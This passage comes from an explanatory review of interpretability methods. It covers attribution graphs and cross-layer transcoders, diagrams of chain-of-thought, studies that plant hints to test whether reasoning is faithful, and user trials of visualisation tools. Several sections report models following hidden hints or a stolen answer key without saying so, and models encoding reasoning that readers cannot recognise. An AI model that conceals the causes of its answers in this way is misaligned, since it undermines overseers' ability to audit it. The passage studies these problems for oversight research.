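| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 makes it far easier to read but lowers its completeness by a third. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses a similar threshold for features but a stricter one for connections, keeping those that carry 95% of the effect instead of 98%.

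The scores in the table apply to the graph before researchers group its nodes. The final diagrams leave out still more, including necessary but obvious parts such as features for recognising a mathematical problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these smaller diagrams explain.

Grouping is necessary because individual features are often too specific. In a test of twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all of them. A box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore combine several features that each cover only some contexts. But what goes into a box depends on what the researcher considers relevant. In the diagram for a prompt about Michael Jordan, one box includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method covered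 all the cases they needed. They leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

Later work has tried to reduce this labour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that produces labelled groups. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that also reads images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

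Other measurements support individual links in the graphs more strongly than long chains. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the small research model and in its corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a path with many steps needs more testing than a path with one.

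If faithfulness is a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, a small diagram can faithfully support a limited claim. The Dallas diagram supports the claim that information about the state affects which capital Haiku names, and the swap confirmed this in Haiku itself. It does not support the claim that its five or six boxes fully describe how Haiku produces the answer. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully.

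This matters most when someone uses a diagram to check that something is absent. If a safety auditor finds no box for deception, the model may not have deceived, or the relevant features may have been in an error node, in the attention weights or among the nodes that pruning removed. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their current method found no problem, that would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

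### One run or a general rule?

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations published a report on this research. They compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one run. An attribution graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it does not directly show the model's general method for addition. Likewise, the Austin graph does not show how the model stores facts in general.

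Researchers need many related prompts to find a rule. Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 in very different texts. In a list of references, it was active just before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year was 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is evidence that Haiku reuses a step of its addition outside arithmetic, which the graph for 36+59 could not have shown.

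Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections between features that hold for every prompt. The transcoder's weights provide these, but many strong connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Weighting each connection by how often both features are active together removes many of these. It also hides cases where one feature keeps another switched off, because the two are rarely active together.

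Dividing a model's computation into features can conceal a general rule. The joint report cites evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix, a kind of spiral, and add them by trigonometry. The graphs instead show a collection of lookup tables. The report suggests that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. A diagram of separate boxes may therefore predict the model's answer to each sum but miss a simpler description that covers them all.

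### Replications and the problem of skipped steps

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Haiku because Anthropic does not release its weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for building graphs of open models and a web page on Neuronpedia for exploring them. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reported that users could now test a graph on the page by intervening on its features. By then, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs there.

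Researchers have reproduced some of the findings on small models. When Gemma 2 2B is given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", it also has active "Texas" features followed by "say Austin" features, as well as shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, tested GPT-2 on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which calls for a number above 11. The graph showed useful features, including one that is active only for years ending near 11 and promotes larger numbers. It also showed a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. Goodfire thinks its results support the method, but also hint that transcoders may divide up a computation differently from the model.

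Training a transcoder for a larger model still takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library intended to make training at scale easier. Neuronpedia (2026) lists a tool whose graphs trace attention, which was missing from the multiple-choice example.

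A more basic criticism is that the cross-layer design can hide steps in the model's calculation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses a toy model whose true steps are known. It finds that the transcoder can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the model's behaviour. Suppose a model first checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and then whether both checks succeeded. If each input is 0 or 1, only four combinations pass. A transcoder could use a separate early feature for each of these combinations and write the final result directly, so the second step would disappear from the graph.

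The training penalty helps to explain why this can happen. For each feature it is proportional to

$$\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert\,a\big)$$

where a is the feature's value, W_dec contains everything the feature writes to any layer, and c is a constant. With c and a equal to 1, two features that each write a vector of length 1 cost 0.76 apiece, or 1.52 together. One feature that writes both vectors, to two different layers, has a combined length of √2 and costs only 0.89. Training therefore favours the single early feature unless the shortcut needs many more of them.

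Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged this danger in 2025. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. Only the longer graph showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing one another. They still preferred the cross-layer transcoder because its graphs are easier to read and attribute less influence to error nodes. On one example prompt, features accounted for 61% of the influence on the answer with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with separate ones. But this score would not detect a skipped step, because a shortcut that reproduces the output perfectly leaves no error.

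They also hoped that making the transcoder match every layer, not just the final answer, would keep it close to the model's own method. An article on Anthropic's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, uses a one-layer model that computes absolute values to show that this is not enough. The model needs only two units, one to pass on positive numbers and another to flip negative ones. A transcoder could match the model's outputs while using an extra feature for one particular number, for instance if that number occurred very often in training. Ameisen and colleagues mainly address such problems by treating each graph as a hypothesis and testing it on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues add that cross-layer transcoders are probably not the best long-term choice.

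The criticism casts more doubt on the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" than on the path through "Texas". A bias towards skipping steps would tend to hide "Texas" rather than invent it, and the swap to "Sacramento" provides separate evidence for that step. But a transcoder that had merged two steps into one would also produce a direct line from "Dallas" to "Austin". If Haiku still favoured "Austin" after someone suppressed the "Texas" box, the cause could be a real shortcut or other Texas features that the researchers had left out of the box.

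## Written reasoning drawn as a tree

Building an attribution graph requires access to a model's weights and a lot of computing time. Reading a chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before their final answer, requires neither. The model takes this text as input when it writes the answer, so the text can affect the answer. Haiku's mistaken account of carrying the 1 could not have affected the sum, because Haiku wrote it after answering.

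These chains are long. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 12 open models, whose median chain lengths ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. Several tools therefore turn the text into a diagram.

### From a page of text to boxes and arrows

Suppose a model has to decide whether 91 is prime and writes: "I can test small divisors. 91 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it looks prime. Wait, I haven't tried 7. 7 × 13 = 91, so 91 isn't prime." A program that draws this as a tree has to decide where each step begins, which earlier steps it builds on, and which steps the model abandoned.

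*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) splits the text at words such as "Therefore" and "However" and merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. "Wait, I haven't tried 7.", the turning point of the example, has only 24 characters, so it would be merged into another box. For one small model's chains, the boundaries agreed 91.5% with those GPT-5 Mini chose. Both sets of boundaries came from programs, and a human reader might divide the text differently.

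The same paper draws the arrows by having a small Llama model assess how the later step in each pair depends on the earlier one and rate the strength from 0 to 10. A chain of 50 steps has 1,225 such pairs. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) instead goes through the steps in order and picks the earlier steps that each one builds on, so lines of reasoning can split and merge. It then collapses unbranched runs of steps into single boxes.

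Tools also mark revisions. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) uses a language model to colour successful steps blue and failed attempts pink, and to start each new attempt from the step it returns to. In the example, "looks prime" would be a pink dead end, and the test of 7 would branch off from "test small divisors". *ReasoningLens* (2026) uses different arrows for backtracking and for separate checks, while *ReTrace* (2025) groups consecutive steps into phases, such as defining the problem and exploring a first solution. A tree can make two attempts look as if the model weighed them side by side, although it wrote the second only after the first.

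*ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) has the model mark the structure of its reasoning, so the structure doesn't have to be guessed. A web page prompts the model to write its steps inside tags, and fixed rules turn the tags into a diagram. The page offers six styles of reasoning, from a single line of steps to several lines that end in a majority vote. The rules extract the steps with nearly 100% accuracy when the model follows the format.

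In one example, a user wants to move from journalism to book editing and chooses the "beam search" style. The model proposes several routes and gives every step a score between 0 and 1. Freelance editing gets 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.8, and a publishing course with internships gets 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.2, so the course ranks higher. The tree looks like the one in the "dunkel" case, which showed partial translations that a search program had kept. Here, though, the model wrote the scores as part of its text, and it could have picked a route first and then chosen scores to match.

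In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give GPT-5.4 a question and its answer, and the model builds a map of premises, objections and conclusions. The map sets out a case for the answer and need not match any steps a model took to reach it.

### Changing a box

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets users change a model's reasoning before it answers. The prototype, HIPPO, takes a chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and has GPT-4o mark its topics and subtopics, which become the branches of a tree. GPT-4o also flags points that depend on something only the user knows. If a chain about a holiday includes the question "Wait, what is the user's budget?", HIPPO stops adding to the tree and the user can reply.

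Users can also edit, add or delete boxes. HIPPO replaces the original reasoning with the revised text, and DeepSeek-R1 writes a new answer from it. When a user points at a sentence in the answer, HIPPO highlights the boxes that GPT-4o has matched to it.

Sixteen people tried HIPPO on one everyday dilemma and an editable plain-text version on another. One dilemma was whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who don't want help. Participants rated nine statements from 1 to 7, including these:

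| Statement | Plain text | HIPPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could easily control the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| I could make sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| The layout made the logic easy to understand | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| I was aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| I feel confident about my decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| I am satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
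| I was cautious when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

With nine comparisons, a strict test would require a p-value below about 0.0056, which only the first two rows meet. The plain-text version also lacked HIPPO's questions to the user. Pang and colleagues think these questions contributed to the sense of control and the awareness of assumptions, so the study cannot show how much the tree itself helped. The study also measured what participants felt they understood, without checking whether they were right. With HIPPO, seven participants became more cautious about the answer and seven became less cautious.

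Other work gives better evidence that edits affect answers. *Vis-CoT* (2025) lets users remove faulty steps from a reasoning graph and add their own premises, and reports accuracy gains of up to 24 percentage points. The users presumably supplied some of the knowledge, but the model still had to use the revised text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts sentences into the reasoning chain, such as one telling the model to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. It reports that the inserted text influences the output and that the model does not disclose this.

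A diagram can therefore be an accurate picture of the text, and changing the text can change the answer. Neither fact shows that the text records everything that produced the answer. The probability of an answer y is

$$P(y\mid x,c)$$

where x is the prompt and c is the chain of thought. An edit to c shows that y depends on c. But attention can also carry information from x to y directly, and a diagram of c does not show this route. Nor does the diagram necessarily show what led the model to write c in the first place.

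HIPPO's highlighting leaves these gaps unfilled. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that it matches boxes to sentences by similarity of meaning, which doesn't establish that one caused the other. As Reif and colleagues point out, ReasonGraph and HIPPO each draw only one output, so another run could produce a different tree.

### Planting a cause and looking for it in the text

Researchers can measure how often written reasoning leaves out a cause by adding a known cause to the question. The best-known experiment is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Young, who later applied the method to other models, Chen's team inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. These included an expert's supposed opinion, a claim that the model had previously chosen a particular option, and an answer key in the question's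 metadata.

The model answers each question with and without the hint. If its answer changes to the hinted option, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Suppose that 1,000 questions contain a hint and 100 answers switch to the hinted option. If the written reasoning mentions the hint in 25 of those cases, a diagram of the reasoning in any of the other 75 could reproduce every sentence and still omit a cause of the answer. These 75 diagrams are 7.5% of the 1,000, and a reader could not tell from them that anything is missing. The count may be slightly too high, because any change to a prompt can alter an answer, and an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint might have caused a few of the same switches.

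Both models date from early 2025. The percentages depend heavily on the model and the test. Young used 498 questions and more explicit hints. Overall, when models switched their answers, their reasoning chains acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the clearer hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. The number of parameters a model uses for each token was only weakly related to its score.

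The share of chains counted as acknowledging a hint depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. For hints that cited a professor, Young's first method searched for phrases such as "professor believes", passed unclear cases to a panel of models, and counted 97.3% of the chains. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the chain depended on the hint, counted only 53.9%. If a chain mentions the professor's opinion but then gives other reasons for the same option, the first method could count it while Claude Sonnet 4 does not. In a diagram, such a chain might have a box for the professor but no arrow from it to the answer.

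It also matters whether the diagram shows the model's reasoning or its final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two separately in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

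A diagram of the explanation in the final answer would therefore have omitted the hint in about 67% of cases, compared with about 12% for a diagram of the full reasoning. The second figure could be too low, because the search counted words such as "source" and "consistent", which also occur in reasoning unrelated to a hint. It could also be too high, because the search would have missed paraphrases.

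Reasoning can also be unfaithful without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) identifies solutions that contain a plainly illogical step but present it as sound. A diagram would show that step as an ordinary arrow. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions in a separate chat, it flagged such a step in all 13 cases that human checkers had confirmed. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors, but the evidence is weak because Claude also raised 40 false alarms among 69 questions.

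### A hint that acts through the text

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. For example, a professor's support for option B might lead a model to write arguments for B and then choose B because of them. Those arguments would be part of the cause even though they never mention the professor.

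To test this, they measured the probability p of the hinted option under different combinations of prompt and chain:

$$\text{direct}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

Here x is the prompt without the hint, x_h is the prompt with it, and c and c_h are the chains the model wrote in response to each. Both effects are averages over many questions. Suppose option B has a probability of 0.10 given x and c, 0.30 given x_h and c, and 0.50 given x and c_h. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.40.

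For hints that cited a professor, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, even though the chains did not mention the hint. This is good evidence that some of the hint's influence on the answer passed through the written text. But the diagram would still mislead a reader who wants to know why the model favoured B, since its boxes would contain arguments for B and nothing about the professor. When the hint was an answer key in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, so the diagram would leave out most of the hint's influence.

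Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question. With the professor hint, at least one of 16 sampled chains mentioned it nearly 90% of the time for the small Gemma model, but less than half the time for the two Llama models. They take the increase with more samples as a sign that single chains are often incomplete. However, a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains would reach 89%, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. A tree drawn from one of that model's chains would omit the hint 87% of the time.

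*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to find where a hint influences a model's reasoning when the reasoning never mentions it. The researcher has the model continue many times from different points in the chain and compares how often each answer results. If the hinted option becomes much more common after a particular sentence, that sentence probably carries some of the hint's influence. A diagram could mark that sentence, even if a reader would have no reason to pick it out from the wording alone.

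### Problems that require written steps

A model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question by picking the suggested letter, without writing down any reasoning. Harder problems may require written steps, because a model has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token. For example, a model with 80 layers might have to follow a ball through 300 swaps of three cups. If each swap takes at least one layer, the model cannot work through them all before its next token. It can, however, write down where the ball is after every few swaps and continue from there. The model then depends on what it has written, so changing "left cup" to "right cup" halfway through should change the answer.

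This gives readers more reason to trust a diagram of a hard calculation than one of an easy choice. But the model might find a shortcut that combines many swaps at once. Even when it needs the written positions, readers may not be able to tell from the text why it chose one method over another. Young also cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning steps in text in ways that human readers would not recognise.

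How much the text matters seems to depend on the task. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains short and inserted mistakes into them, and according to Young, the effect on Claude models' answers varied substantially between tasks. Young's companion paper cites two 2026 studies. Ye and colleagues found that text after the first 70–85% of a chain has a diminishing influence on the answer, and Boppana and colleagues found that models often settle on an answer early and keep writing. In a diagram, the boxes closest to the answer may therefore have affected it least.

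Incomplete reasoning can still help catch misconduct. The AI evaluation organisation METR has argued that reasoning text can be informative even when it is unfaithful, and Young thinks the hint results support this. When models used a supposedly stolen answer key, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 79.4% of their reasoning chains acknowledged it. An auditor who draws and reads many chains would probably discover the problem, even though some of the diagrams would not show it.

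Training can change this, however. Young reports that after Chen and colleagues trained a model in a way that increased its reliance on hints, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Results for one model are therefore a poor guide to its successor. Before relying on diagrams of a new model's reasoning, an auditor could plant hints, much as Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in training data, and count how many of the hints appear in the boxes.

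## What readers learn from these pictures

Planting hints can show whether a diagram leaves out a cause, but not what readers conclude from the diagram. Trials with readers can measure four outcomes that are easily confused: whether people like a tool, feel better informed after using it, know more about how transformers work, or can predict what this particular model will do with a new input. Someone could enjoy a page about attention, feel that she understands it, and correctly answer that each position draws only on earlier tokens, and still not know whether the model will continue "actor: actress, pilot:" with "copilot" or "steward".

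### Sixty-one beginners and two tools

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens, their page that lets users read intermediate layers as words and copy activations between prompts, with Transformer Explainer, which draws GPT-2's whole computation. They recruited people online who had no formal background in AI but were at least moderately interested in it, and randomly assigned each person to one tool. They removed six people from the analysis, four of whom had kept resubmitting the screening survey, changing their stated AI background, until they qualified. That left 32 people who used PatchLens and 29 who used Transformer Explainer. These participants were new to the theory, but most already used generative AI several times a week.

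Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions. One was about a model that writes "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin". The correct answer is that the model generated the "99%" in the same way as the rest of the sentence. Another was about what a chatbot produces when a user asks why it gave an answer. The correct answer is more generated text, which is not a record of the model's internal steps. These facts are useful, but they apply to language models in general. Participants did not have to explain or predict any particular output of the model they had been examining.

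PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 questions correctly, compared with 8.66 for Transformer Explainer users. The 95% confidence interval for this 1.22-question difference runs from 2.78 in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens.

A trial of this size could miss a difference that matters. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.78 questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about

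$$(1.96+0.84)\times 0.78\approx 2.2$$

questions. Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors that counts as significant, and 0.84 is the extra distance that puts 80% of trials past that point. If the true advantage of Transformer Explainer were exactly the 1.22 questions observed, a trial like this would detect it only about a third of the time. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 200 people.

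The interval includes zero, so the trial does not show that Transformer Explainer teaches better than PatchLens. Nor does it show that the tools teach equally well, which would require the whole interval to lie within a margin chosen in advance, such as one question. This interval extends to 2.78 questions in Transformer Explainer's favour, more than a fifth of the test. The trial is evidence against a large advantage for PatchLens, because the interval excludes any advantage above about a third of a question.

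Other details could have shifted the scores. The Transformer Explainer group was already more interested in AI before the trial. One question also depended on the word "weights", which Transformer Explainer uses and the PatchLens tutorial avoids. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 points out of 12. With all 13 questions counted and the six excluded people put back, it shrinks to 0.54 points. Transformer Explainer stays ahead in every version, but the margin of error around the gap always includes zero. The trial also didn't test people beforehand or include a group without a tool, so it can't show how much either page taught. Guessing would give 3.25 right answers on average, but regular chatbot users may have known more than that before they started.

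### Prompts, effort and confidence

Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Many of these prompts adapted an exercise. In one exercise, the tutorial has the model complete "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is" to show that the prompt is its only context. One participant rewrote this to ask about a favourite kind of pet. Another, after seeing a list of false sums, wrote that cats are made up of small mice and had the model complete a sentence about dogs. Transformer Explainer users ran 27 prompts, 26 of which were the sentence already on the screen with words added.

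This is good evidence that a tool's design affects what people try, but not that they understood the results. PatchLens can't display anything until someone runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests that learners try one of their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence it has already processed. People may also praise a feature that others barely use. In the earlier trial of Transformer Explainer by Cho and colleagues, 26 of the 30 users named interactivity among its most helpful features, and many singled out entering their own text.

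PatchLens users also reported less mental effort, with a median of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 8 for Transformer Explainer (p = 0.009). Lincroft and colleagues compared four ratings of the experience, and this was the only clear difference. It would remain significant after a strict correction for four comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. The difference is hard to interpret, because PatchLens teaches few technical terms and may have felt easier because there was less to learn. In written comments, 13 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with three of the 32 PatchLens users. Eleven PatchLens users and three Transformer Explainer users mentioned trouble operating the interface. These counts are rough, since the two researchers who sorted the comments often disagreed at first.

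After the test, participants rated how well they could explain each topic. PatchLens users rated themselves higher than Transformer Explainer users did (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5), although they had answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%). In both groups, people who rated themselves higher also tended to score higher (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52), so the ratings are somewhat informative. But a trial that collected only ratings would have put PatchLens slightly ahead.

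### Thirteen philosophy students

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students ran code in a notebook to apply the logit lens to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Ten completed the workshop, and nine of them found something potentially interesting using their own prompts.

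The students had much more trouble working out what their findings meant. The student who saw "steward" in the intermediate layers did not know how to draw a firm conclusion from this about the model's general behaviour. To do so, she would have had to try many occupations, vary the word pairs before them, and count how often a stereotyped word appeared. Another student produced many variants of a prompt, but then had more graphs than they could read.

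A third looked for signs that the model plans rhymes. The first prompt produced a common word that didn't rhyme, and only a revised one gave the intended result. Revising a prompt is normal when setting up an experiment, but someone who remembers only the version that worked will think the pattern is more common than it is.

The workshop also made some students more confident in explaining how models generate text and others less confident. Those whose confidence fell had been the most confident at the start. One of them, who had studied computer science, reported understanding "a lot less" than before. Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as a correction of overconfidence, because the same students were making competent observations. That is plausible, but they gave no knowledge test that could confirm it. Several students also said they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations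 with the instructors, not because of anything it had shown them.

### Feeling informed without scoring higher

The trial of Transformer Explainer provides the clearest evidence that self-ratings can mislead. Cho and colleagues divided 90 non-experts into three groups of 30 and gave each group either the tool, a well-known illustrated blog post or a popular video. Participants could study for up to 45 minutes and then took a seven-question quiz without looking back at the material. The quiz covered topics such as why a model has several attention heads and how temperature affects the text.

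Transformer Explainer users answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than people who watched a video or read a blog. Video viewers rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored as low as the blog readers. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted to having forgotten the details by the time of the quiz. A smooth narrative can make people feel they have understood something they can't recall.

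The advantage on the quiz is real evidence, though not overwhelming. Cho and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for their tool, and their p-values of 0.021 would be about 0.04 in a two-sided test. They also excluded 38 of the 128 participants for failing simple questions about the material, rushing the quiz or spending too little time studying. If more people skimmed the article because it was dull, these exclusions would have left its group with unusually patient readers. Two of the three instructors who helped choose the learning objectives were also co-authors, although the quiz covered only topics that all three resources explained. The PatchLens trial is somewhat reassuring, because another team wrote the questions and Transformer Explainer still had the higher average.

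In an earlier comparison, 74% of 145 people preferred Transformer Explainer to a blog post. Some of them found the tool hard to get started with, so Cho and colleagues added a guided tour. The comparison shows that people liked the tool, but only the later quiz tested whether people learned from it.

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, ran a much larger trial with 605 adults in the United States. Its 12 groups combined four topics with three conditions: an interactive page, the same material as a PDF, or no tutorial. The interactive page on language models was Google PAIR's fill-in-the-blank page, the source of the chart about Jane and Jim. At the start and end of the trial, participants read scenarios based on real incidents, chose the main problem and picked suitable remedies.

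Scores on the language-model topic fell in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp than fairness or diversity because they work with probabilities. Lincroft and colleagues think the problem may instead be how the page represents the model. Neither suggestion explains why scores also fell among the 51 people who had seen no tutorial. The simplest explanation is that the second set of questions was harder than the first. If so, the drop is weak evidence about the page.

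People became more confident in their AI literacy after using the interactive page about language models, with their average self-rating rising from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5. The ratings covered statements such as "I can think of new uses for AI", which people could sincerely agree with after enjoying any short introduction to the subject.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that interactive pages improve AI literacy, but they base this mainly on improvements within each group. For example, scores on how datasets reflect their makers' views rose from 53% to 67% with the interactive page, but also from 46% to 58% with no tutorial. Across all topics, after allowing for starting scores, the interactive group scored only four percentage points higher than the group without a tutorial, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.127), and one point higher than the PDF group.

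The best result for the interactive pages came from questions on topics that people had not studied, where the group without a tutorial scored 14 points lower (p = 0.001). The PDF group, however, did not differ significantly from the interactive group. Zhao and colleagues also count transfer as successful when a group's scores on studied and unstudied topics do not differ significantly. This treats an undetected difference as equality, a mistake that readers could easily make with the PatchLens results too. A group that had learned nothing about its own topic could also pass this test.

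### Adding text, and asking experienced users

Explanations generated by a model might help people who find diagrams hard to read. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web page that shows shaded text, maps of activations and circuit diagrams for a 7-billion-parameter model called OLMo-2. A second, larger model writes an explanation of each picture, using the picture and a summary of its data.

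Eighteen computer science undergraduates used all three kinds of page and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Novices got 95% right and the most experienced students 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not significant, and Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the text helped to close the gap between novices and experienced students. But with 18 people, a correlation is significant only if it is about 0.47 or higher, and scores this close to the maximum leave little room for experience to matter. Nobody used the pages without the text, so the high scores could equally come from easy questions, from the pictures, or from the person running the session, whom the students often asked for help.

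The students found the shaded text confusing and gave it the lowest rating for ease of use, a median of 3 out of 5. They gave a three-dimensional map of activations a median of 5 out of 5 for clarity. It was a PCA map, so it could look clear and still hide distinct groups. The study did not test whether students would notice this.

Eidt and Feldhus also built an automatic check on the generated text. For one type of shaded text, 59 of 68 claims passed. But the check mostly compares each claim with the data behind the picture, so a sentence that accurately describes an unfaithful heat map would pass, and might make the heat map more convincing. The model that wrote the text also judges whether looser claims, such as those about what early layers do, are plausible.

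Li and colleagues tested *ConceptViz*, the system for searching and checking features, in a smaller study with more experienced users. All 12 were computer science students who had taken part in research on language models. After a 20-minute introduction, the students looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and then explored a concept of their choice. Their average ratings for ten statements about the system ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5.

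Students gave one of their highest ratings, 4.58, to a statement that the steering display lets users observe a feature's causal effect on the output. This shows that they were satisfied with the display, but not that they drew correct conclusions from it. Li and colleagues report no score for whether people chose a good feature and no comparison with another tool. One student said that users sometimes need several steering attempts to find something meaningful, which raises the same problem as the revised rhyme prompt. A stronger test would give some features wrong labels and count how many users noticed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to novices.

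### Misreading shaded words

In shaded text, readers' judgements of how important a word was to the model can depend on more than its shade, even though the rule that darker means more important seems to need no instruction. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with sentences from restaurant reviews, shaded by integrated gradients. People's judgements were also affected by the word's length, capital letters, its grammatical relation to other words, and how many sentences they had already rated.

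Word length might matter because a longer word covers a larger coloured area. At the same shade, "unsatisfactory" has almost five times as many coloured letters as "bad". Schuff and colleagues also suspected that readers' own beliefs would interfere. A reader who expects a word like "awful" to matter in a review might see it as more important to the model than its shade indicates.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports the same four effects for longer Wikipedia texts, using both SHAP values and random shading. Random colours contain no information about any model, so if people still consistently judge words differently according to their length, the cause must be the reader or the display. The study also finds that the words next to a shaded word affect how important it seems.

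These findings mean that a heat map can be entirely faithful and still mislead readers. Bastings and colleagues could confirm that a method ranked a planted token first, but a long word in a slightly lighter shade might draw a reader's attention more. Printing the score beside each word would remove the difference in coloured area, though readers could still trust their own opinions over the numbers. Designers would have to test that version with readers too and find out how large each effect is, since a statistically significant bias may be too small to change anyone's conclusion.

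### Trust that follows the evidence

Misreading a picture does the most harm when it leads people to trust a wrong answer. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, cited by Lincroft and colleagues, even machine-learning practitioners trusted interpretability tools too much and applied the results beyond what the methods support. Lincroft and colleagues describe the evidence on trust in language models as mixed, since explanations helped people adjust their trust appropriately in some studies but inflated it in others.

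People should trust a model more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong, so more trust is not a good result in itself. *Find By Idea*, a master's thesis (Martens, 2025), tested a display with this aim. The display shows the training examples most similar to the user's question, with the top three on a podium. Participants asked a small Llama model six questions without the display and six with it. In each set, one question had two training examples with conflicting answers. A significant number of participants lowered their trust when the display showed the conflict.

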